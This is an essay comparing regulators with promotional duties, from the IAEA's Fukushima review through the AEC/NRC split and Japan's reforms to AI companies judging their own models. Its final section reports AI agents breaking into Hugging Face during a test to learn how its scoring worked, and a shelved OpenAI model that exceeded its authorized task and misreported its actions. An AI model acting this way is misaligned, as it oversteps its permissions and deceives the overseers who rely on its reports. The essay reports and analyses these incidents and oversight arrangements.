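China objected more forcefully than any other government and banned all Japanese seafood on 24 August 2023, the day the release began. Its officials argued that the IAEA had reviewed only the option Japan preferred, and that the agency's report could not make the release legitimate. Liu Senlin, the Chinese expert on the task force, told the newspaper Global Times that the agency had finished the report hastily and that the outside experts had limited influence on it.

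Liu's complaint is about procedure, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the agency did not publish the experts' individual opinions. There is more reason to doubt that China's import ban was about safety. Some Chinese nuclear plants discharge more tritium in a year than Fukushima is allowed to. Chinese officials reply, correctly, that water from a working reactor has not touched melted fuel. Fukushima's water has, so the safety of its release depends on how well ALPS removes the other substances. In September 2024 China and Japan agreed on extra sampling under the IAEA, with Chinese participation. China began lifting the ban in June 2025 but halted imports again that November, during a quarrel with Japan over Taiwan, although the water had not changed.

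### Sampling, and the position in 2026

The IAEA relied only partly on TEPCO's figures. Before the release, it had several laboratories measure samples of the same treated water, and it concluded in May 2023 that TEPCO could measure accurately. It also opened an office at the plant, where its staff test each batch. One batch contained 284 becquerels of tritium per litre, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA report confirms safety of discharged Fukushima water*, less than a fifth of TEPCO's own limit. The staff found tritium far below the limit in all of the first 19 batches, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge*.

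The agency published its latest review on 30 April 2026, after a visit in December 2025. The task force found nothing inconsistent with the standards and reaffirmed the 2023 conclusions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Opposition continues in the Pacific, where campaigners asked the Forum's leaders, before their 54th meeting in Solomon Islands, to take a firm stand against the release.

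These results show whether TEPCO is doing what it promised, but they cannot show whether another method would have been better. The most interesting tests are still to come, because TEPCO will be emptying tanks for decades and some of them held much dirtier water than others.

### Did promotion shape the review?

Critics who blame the dual mandate can cite two statements by Grossi. In April 2021, before the task force existed, he said in a video that Japan's plan was "both technically feasible and in line with international practice". Wauchope's *Why we cannot trust the International Atomic Energy Agency* also quotes him as tying the future of nuclear energy to the success of the release. The article gives no source for this quotation, and it misquotes the consultation clause of the 1959 agreement, replacing "agreement" with "consent", which makes the clause sound more like a veto. If the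 Grossi quotation is accurate, the head of the agency reviewing the release believed that the future of the technology it promotes depended on the outcome.

The video is more serious because nobody disputes it. Grossi's defenders can say he was repeating what the agency already thought, since earlier IAEA missions had judged sea release feasible and many plants discharge tritium. But announcing a favourable view before beginning a review would be poor practice in any inspectorate, because it gives everyone a reason to doubt the result.

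Neither statement shows that the finding was wrong. The task force included experts from countries that opposed the release, the laboratory comparison supported TEPCO's measurements, and monitoring results since 2023 have matched the agency's predictions. The panel's scientists are competent and have no duty to promote nuclear power, but their objections concern missing data, alternatives to the release and its justification, and do not depend on doses being higher than TEPCO estimated. There is little sign that independent experts have reached a harsher conclusion about radiation dose from the same data.

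Makhijani told RNZ, for *PIF panelist hits back at IAEA 'Fukushima is safe' decision* (2023), that Japan wanted the IAEA's approval and could not have gone ahead if the agency had advised against the plan, though he conceded that the decision was legally Japan's. If he is right, the agency could have asked for broader terms for its review in July 2021, when Japan needed its approval. Nobody has produced evidence that it tried, or that it held back to protect nuclear power. A simpler reason for the agency to accept a narrow question is that it reviews safety only by invitation, and the host can decline to invite it.

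The agency's standards also partly shield it from criticism, because they make governments and regulators responsible for ensuring that a practice is justified. According to Makhijani, Japan's regulator had not considered the effect on other Pacific countries when the panel met with it in mid-2023. Governments could also have asked the WHO to assess the health effects. The IAEA's summary does not mention the WHO having a role in the task force.

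## Countries that split nuclear regulators from nuclear promoters

For twenty years one American agency developed nuclear reactors, encouraged companies to buy them and decided whether they were safe enough to run. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012. Both countries eventually separated the two jobs, and most other countries with nuclear power have promised by treaty to do so. Memos and testimony show American officials holding back safety findings to protect a programme they were promoting. Critics of the IAEA have looked for similar evidence there without success. Separation removed that conflict in the United States but did much less to reduce pressure from industry and politicians, and the country has been weakening the separation since 2025.

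### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's nuclear weapons programme and its monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law opened the technology to private companies and required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, these jobs proved incompatible in a single agency. Both historians wrote for the AEC's successor, which had some interest in looking better than the AEC, but they defend the AEC on several points.

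A company that wanted to build a reactor applied to the AEC. The agency's regulatory staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The AEC's five commissioners, who were also responsible for persuading companies to apply, then made the decision. They wanted reactors to be safe, since one bad accident could have destroyed the industry. But they also worried that regulation would hold the industry back, and in 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it got started.

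The commissioners had to choose between these aims in 1956, when a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie near Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Before the AEC had decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that they would not ordinarily have issued it, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The governor of Michigan asked for the advisory committee's report, but the AEC refused. The plant, later called Fermi 1, suffered a partial meltdown in October 1966, though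 nobody was hurt.

Congress considered splitting the AEC after this quarrel. Congressional staff advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people for a separate regulator. The 1946 consultants had made a related argument for keeping the two functions together. Congress instead required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licensing cases and hold public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked both changes, and the hearings later damaged it badly.

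### The dispute over emergency cooling

In the late 1960s utilities ordered many more reactors, and much bigger ones. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The bigger reactors also created a safety problem. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Experts trusted the containment building to hold whatever escaped in a small reactor, but in a large one the molten fuel might break through. Safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which is meant to flood the core with water within a minute or so of the pipe breaking.

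The AEC had very little experimental evidence that these systems would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at its test station in Idaho ran small tests with an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break that had drained the model. The model was too crude to prove that real systems would fail, but the tests showed that the AEC's computer programs had predicted the wrong result.

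According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC then tried to keep the results out of public view and even withheld them from the congressional committee that supervised it. The timing was awkward because utilities wanted quicker licences and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder. In June 1971 the commissioners adopted "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling before the task force studying the problem had finished its work. Every reactor operating or ready for a licence could meet them, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an early-1970s account sympathetic to the AEC's opponents.

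Those opponents were mainly the Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a coalition of about sixty citizens' groups. They challenged the criteria in hearings on individual reactors until the AEC agreed to a national hearing, which opened in January 1972. The board that heard the evidence consisted of AEC employees (Ford and Kendall, *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, 1974). Ford and Kendall were two of the leading challengers, but nobody disputes the board's makeup. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

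The AEC's own experts did it the most harm. On 1 June 1971 Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed emergency cooling systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had told the task force that nobody could predict the systems' performance confidently enough to license reactors. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist from the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. The task force's chairman, when asked, said that a dissenting member understood a disputed point better than he did.

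### What happened to the dissenters

Early in January 1972, as the hearing was about to begin, the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post and Colmar asked for a transfer. Rosen had not yet testified, so his move cannot have been punishment for his testimony, though it may have been punishment for his memo. Curtis Haire's case is more troubling. Haire managed reactor safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor, and he testified in April that the AEC had made his laboratory remove most of its discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He later lost his post and went to "program development". His employers denied any connection, but their president had warned that staff whose comments damaged relations with the AEC might not keep the same positions.

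The censorship came from the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology. Its director, Milton Shaw, controlled the development of new reactors and all research on reactor safety. When a lawyer asked him whether his office censored reports, he said that it did in the sense the lawyer meant, because reports should be factual and not speculative. Haire believed that the division wanted to avoid having to answer public questions about safety. Shaw's office had also cancelled the Oak Ridge experiments on damaged fuel rods in June 1971, shortly after they began to produce worrying results. From 1965 to 1968, according to the journalist Robert Gillette, the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million that Congress had provided for safety research, 8.5 per cent of the total. Some of the money went to the breeder reactor.

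These episodes are hard to explain without the AEC's dual mandate. Utilities would have pressed any regulator for quick licences, but a regulator that developed no reactors would have had no breeder to spend the safety money on, and Shaw could not have edited a separate agency's safety research. The AEC had already divided the work on paper, with Harold Price, the Director of Regulation, running the licensing staff apart from Shaw's division. But both men answered to the same commissioners, much as the IAEA's nuclear energy and nuclear safety departments answer to one Director General.

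In December 1973 the AEC issued its final rules, which were somewhat stricter than the interim ones. They lowered the maximum temperature allowed for fuel rods in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. From 1978, a larger test reactor in Idaho simulated the accident with nuclear fuel, and the fuel stayed cooler than the rules assumed. The cooling systems would probably have worked, but in 1971 the AEC had acted as if it knew this when it did not.

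### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman in August 1971, told the industry that autumn not to expect the agency to fight the industry's battles, and described the AEC as a referee. He also asked the Oak Ridge scientists to testify freely. Yet Rosen and Haire lost their posts while Schlesinger was in charge, so a well-meaning chairman was not enough to protect them.

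President Gerald Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act* on 11 October 1974. It split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving licensing and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress declared the separation to be in the public interest, but safety was only one motive. The Arab oil embargo had made energy urgent, and Nixon had asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The industry, which complained of delays, and its opponents, who compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, could both support a split.

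The NRC started work in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. No promotional programme could now override its safety decisions. It used some of this freedom in January 1979, when it withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a large AEC-commissioned study that had made reactor accidents look rare. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the signs, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped.

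President Carter's commission of inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The accident had started with a small fault, whereas the AEC and then the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. These were failures of attention more than conflicts of interest, and moving the staff to a new agency did not change what they had learned to look for. The split did not end protests from within either. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned in 1976 over what he considered poor safeguards at the Indian Point plant near New York.

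After Three Mile Island the NRC suspended new operating licences for about a year, tightened operator training and put at least two resident inspectors at each plant site. It then licensed more than 40 reactors in nine years. In 2001, in a decision that looks like one from the AEC's time, it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection. The next year workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had driven much of the decision. The case suggests that a regulator can become too lenient towards its industry even when it has no duty to promote it. But the public learned of this from an official whose job was to investigate the agency, and the AEC had no equivalent.

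### Japan's regulator inside the ministry

Japan's arrangement before 2012 was less extreme than the AEC's, since private utilities built and ran the power reactors. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001, licensed and inspected them. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office checked NISA's work but had little power.

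In June 2007, at Japan's invitation, an IAEA team reviewed NISA. It found the regulator "effectively independent" of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly. Evidence against that finding emerged in July 2011, when Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting about plutonium fuel.

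The IAEA's promotional duty may have made a harsh verdict less welcome, but the way such reviews work could also explain the mild one. The teams consist mostly of senior regulators from other countries, who work from documents and interviews for a week or two, and a host government is unlikely to tell them that its regulator stage-manages public meetings. The agency also had an interest in exposing a weak regulator before an accident happened. The review is better evidence that invited inspections miss problems than that anyone wanted to overlook them.

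After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. In its report of July 2012, the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power to the plant, but NISA did not make sure that TEPCO acted. NISA also knew that, after the attacks of September 2001, the NRC had ordered emergency measures for plants that lost large areas to fire or explosion, but it did not pass these measures on to Japanese utilities. The commission thought they might have prevented the accident.

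The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both older bodies in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, Parliament must approve its five commissioners, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of its first employees came from NISA, as the NRC's had come from the AEC, but its decisions were quite different from NISA's. It issued stricter standards in 2013, and no reactor ran in Japan from September of that year until August 2015. In November 2024 it formally rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because of a possible active fault beneath it.

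The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns made people heat their homes less and caused more deaths than the accident itself. Many of the shutdowns came before the new authority existed, so it is responsible for only part of this effect. Critics of the industry complain instead that the separation is weakening. In 2023 the government moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the regulator's law to one that the economy ministry administers. The authority accepted the change by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari dissented, objecting that neither new science nor safety required it.

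### The rule that governments adopted

After Chernobyl, governments negotiated the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, under the IAEA's auspices. It came into force in 1996. Article 8(2) requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator and any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The word "effective" is open to interpretation, and Japan, a party throughout NISA's existence, maintained that its arrangement complied. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking this rule. Parties report on their own compliance and discuss one another's reports confidentially at meetings.

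The IAEA's safety standards contain a similar rule. Its *Fundamental Safety Principles*, quoted in the IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, call for "an independent regulatory body". The more detailed requirements are that governments keep the regulator functionally separate from any organisation whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence its decisions. The agency sends teams around the world to check whether regulators meet this standard.

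The IAEA has a dual mandate, but it is not legally bound by its own rule that regulators be separate from promoters. The treaty puts its duties on "each Contracting Party", and the IAEA is not one. It keeps the treaty's documents and provides the secretariat for its meetings. The treaty also defines a regulator as a body with legal authority to grant licences, and the agency licenses no power plants. The safety standards are addressed to governments, which can choose whether to adopt them.

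The IAEA must apply its standards to its own operations, which include laboratories that handle radioactive material, and it has a small internal regulator for them. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, outside reviewers advised the agency to consider formalising arrangements to keep that regulator independent, and to make sure it had enough staff and money. The agency therefore applies the separation rule, at least in part, to its laboratories, but not to its safety advice or its estimates of harm.

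Defenders of the IAEA can reasonably say that the rule separating regulators from promoters exists because licensing decisions are final and the agency's advice is not. But governments adopted the rule because they thought promoters make poor judges, and assessing an accident also requires judgement. The reason for the rule therefore supports the agency's critics, even though its lawyers have the stronger case on what the treaty requires.

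### Why an agency neglects one of its jobs

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general account of this problem in 1991. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others, even if the worker is honest and the employer cares about all the tasks equally.

Imagine an agency with 100 staff to divide between promotion and safety. Suppose the public benefit of each job is the square root of the number of people doing it, which means that the first few people achieve the most. The best division is 50 and 50, for a total benefit of

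√50 + √50 = 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1 (after rounding).

Now suppose Congress notices every new reactor but only half of the benefit of safety work, because an accident that never happens attracts no attention. If the agency divides its staff evenly, it gets credit for 7.1 + 3.5 = 10.6. If it puts 80 people on promotion and 20 on safety, it gets 8.9 + 2.2 = 11.2, the most credit it can get. The true benefit then falls to 8.9 + 4.5 = 13.4, and the safety part of it falls by more than a third, even though nobody in the agency has lied or taken a bribe.

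One remedy is to reward promotion less. Another is to create a separate agency with 50 staff who work only on safety. This works only if Congress funds all 50. If Congress undervalues safety work, it may fund only 20, but that choice would be visible in the budget, whereas the AEC moved money quietly between programmes.

In the same example, a split can also do harm. Suppose safety staff who work beside reactor designers are 20 per cent more effective, as the 1946 consultants might have predicted. The joint agency would then put about 26 people on safety, and the total benefit would be 14.7, which is higher than two separate agencies could achieve. The safety benefit would still be lower, at 6.2 against 7.1 with separate agencies. Whether a split is worthwhile therefore depends on how much inspectors learn from builders, and on how much more a country cares about safety than about everything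 else. A safety agency is also biased, because it takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for useful plants.

### Evidence from other regulators

Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation at George Washington University, compared American federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), using the government's own ratings of their programmes. Regulators that also had other duties scored worse on average than those that only regulated. This fits the theory that combining duties weakens regulation, but governments do not assign duties at random, so agencies with mixed duties may simply have harder jobs. Carrigan does not recommend splitting them as a rule. Where two jobs depend on each other, separate agencies have to coordinate, which can do more harm than the conflict between the jobs did.

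Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, the government split the service into three. He doubts the obvious explanation, that the pursuit of revenue had corrupted safety regulation, because the service had already kept its revenue collectors apart from its offshore regulators, and politicians in both parties had wanted more drilling. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight, including in its accident investigations.

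In aviation, the United States changed only the wording of an agency's mandate. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as make it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people aboard, Congress removed much of the promotional language from the law. Legislators said they meant to address a public perception of conflict, not to change how the agency worked. Two decades later, the agency left much of the safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The agency no longer had any duty to promote Boeing, but it had too few experts of its own and had long been in the habit of trusting the company.

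The reforms went furthest where the new regulator had its own leaders, a budget that legislators could see, and the power to refuse approval. Japan's authority had all three from the start and used them. Even this comparison is weak, since each reform followed a disaster that would have made any regulator more careful for a while.

### The American reversal

By the 2020s many American politicians thought the NRC had become too cautious. Utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between the mid-1970s and the 2000s. Supporters of the NRC blame high costs, slower growth in electricity demand and cheap gas, but regulation added to those costs. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed by 88 votes to 2. It cut some licensing fees and required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear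 energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes the NRC as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Under it, the NRC should weigh a reactor's benefits as well as its risks. This is a sensible answer to a safety agency's bias toward caution, and it still falls short of a duty to promote nuclear power.

President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, on 23 May 2025. The order sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. It also tells the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, on which projections of deaths from Chernobyl depend. In the order, Trump accuses the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power, and complains that only two reactors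 licensed since 1978 have entered service. A companion order lets the Energy Department, which promotes reactors, authorise some test reactors itself.

On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. The White House defended the president's right to remove officials within his own branch of government, according to *Leadership at the NRC* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which also noted similar removals at other independent agencies. Nearly 30 former NRC staff and a former chair objected, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Former NRC staff members criticize Trump's firing of Hanson* (2025). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours nuclear power, also objected, warning in a statement quoted in E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership* that arbitrary removals could delay the nuclear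 expansion the president wanted.

At a Senate hearing later that year, Bradley Crowell, a Democrat and one of the remaining commissioners, said that "on any given day, I could be fired" for reasons unknown. The NRC had lost 143 employees between January and June, according to E&E News' *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*, and Crowell thought further losses would make it hard to do credible safety reviews on the new timetable. The chairman, David Wright, replied that nothing would compromise safety and that he would stand by his decisions whatever the outside pressure. But he confirmed that an administration official had told the NRC it would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had approved, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Dem NRC Members Warn They Could Be Fired Over Safety Decisions*. S&P Global reported that an Energy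 Department employee was working inside the NRC to help carry out the order.

Supporters of the changes have good arguments. Delay can harm people if coal and gas plants run in place of reactors, and deadlines can make reviews faster without making them more lenient. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, after about 18 months and ahead of schedule. Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the NRC had rushed and left questions for later. Like the reactor the AEC approved near Detroit in 1956, the Wyoming plant is a fast reactor, and its permit process allows construction to begin before every question has been answered. But the NRC knows far more about such reactors than the AEC did, and its reviewers published their reasoning.

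Openness may be the bigger worry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more reactors, objects in *Safeguarding Public Trust* that neither industry nor outside experts could see how the NRC was drafting its new rules. During the October 2025 government shutdown, a notice on the NRC's website listed work on the executive order among the few activities that would continue, alongside critical health and safety functions.

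The worst predictions had not come true by mid-2026. The commission had only three members in September 2025 (NRC, *All Employees Meeting*, 2025), but it was back to five by May 2026, including Crowell and the other Democrat, Matthew Marzano (NRC, *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity*, 2026). The new chairman, Ho Nieh, had spent much of his career at the NRC before joining a nuclear utility. Nobody can yet tell whether safety decisions have become worse, since reactors approved under the new timetable will take years to build.

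Congress has not repealed the 1974 law, and the NRC and the Energy Department are still separate. Wellock and Boyle (2025) note in *Atomic Fission* that both agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. But the separation depended on commissioners whom the president could not easily remove. If he can dismiss them over a safety decision, the regulator and the promoter both answer to him, as Price and Shaw both answered to the AEC's commissioners.

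## AI companies and government AI offices that hold both jobs

The United States eventually took reactor licensing away from the agency that promoted reactors. Neither the United States nor Britain has a regulator that must approve a powerful AI model before the public can use it, so the company that builds a model normally decides whether it is safe to release. The government offices that test some models belong to administrations that want more AI, and the offices get access to the newest American models only if the companies, and sometimes the White House, agree. In 2026 one developer held back a product because it failed the company's own safety tests, and another dropped a safety pledge that might have slowed it down.

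### How a company judges its own model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level would make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

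Staff test each major model against these thresholds. They try to find out what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards, so testing a version that refuses dangerous requests would be of little use. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision.

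Everyone below the board in this process works for the company, and many employees hold shares in it. They have good reason to avoid a disaster, which could ruin the firm, but they also know how a delay would hurt the company. The company can also rewrite its thresholds. The 2025 version already let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

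### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said it would not release the model, which had failed to meet the company's standards for safety and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). OpenAI's own staff tested the model and found that it sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

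Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's reasons. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press did not identify. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard, but that Jain said these gains were not enough. None of the three accounts names the person who made the final decision.

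One day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month. But it kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost an improvement rather than its main product. The gap may also have been short, since Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

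The case shows that a developer can rule against its own product. It is a fairly easy test, though, because a company selling an assistant for long, unsupervised tasks has a commercial reason to hold back one that would annoy customers by ignoring instructions and misreporting its work. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its models had broken into outside computer systems that summer. A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that mainly endangered other people. If OpenAI had released such a model after a close internal argument, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

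In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's September decision is some evidence against the allegation about its culture. But the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages, which would be much better evidence of how it makes such decisions than anything now public.

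### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

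This may well be true, but it is also a convenient argument for a company in a race, and every competitor can make it about the others. The original pledge mattered most when pausing would set the company back, which it does most when rivals are close behind. The new policy removes the pledge in those circumstances.

Anthropic did not break its rule, and it published the change, so anyone could criticise it. The change also does not show that Anthropic released a model it thought unsafe. But it is better evidence that commercial pressure affects how a company judges itself than OpenAI's decision is, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason for relaxing a safety commitment. If a pause works only when rivals pause too, no company can achieve one alone, so it was natural that in September, after the change, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to "pace the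 frontier".

### Who lets the outsiders in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, a more specific and stranger motive than the usual explanation that they were stealing the answers.

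To OpenAI's credit, it let an outside group publish an embarrassing account of its systems. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have invited investigators to look at an incident that only its own staff had noticed.

On 12 September Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but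 it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR is the only one at the top level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

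The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator, while it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should also have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the loss would hurt the people who run the joint group.

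OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI limits the team's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

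| Outside check | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Unclear | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, under Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Anthropic | METR, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, under the same plan | Anthropic | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture, with limited rights |
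| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Apollo, with redactions |

The rules on talking to staff may matter most. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. The most damaging evidence against the Atomic Energy Commission came from its own experts, and OpenAI's rules would make such evidence harder to collect.

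OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite the assessors. He thinks they are credible and their work is valuable, but that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

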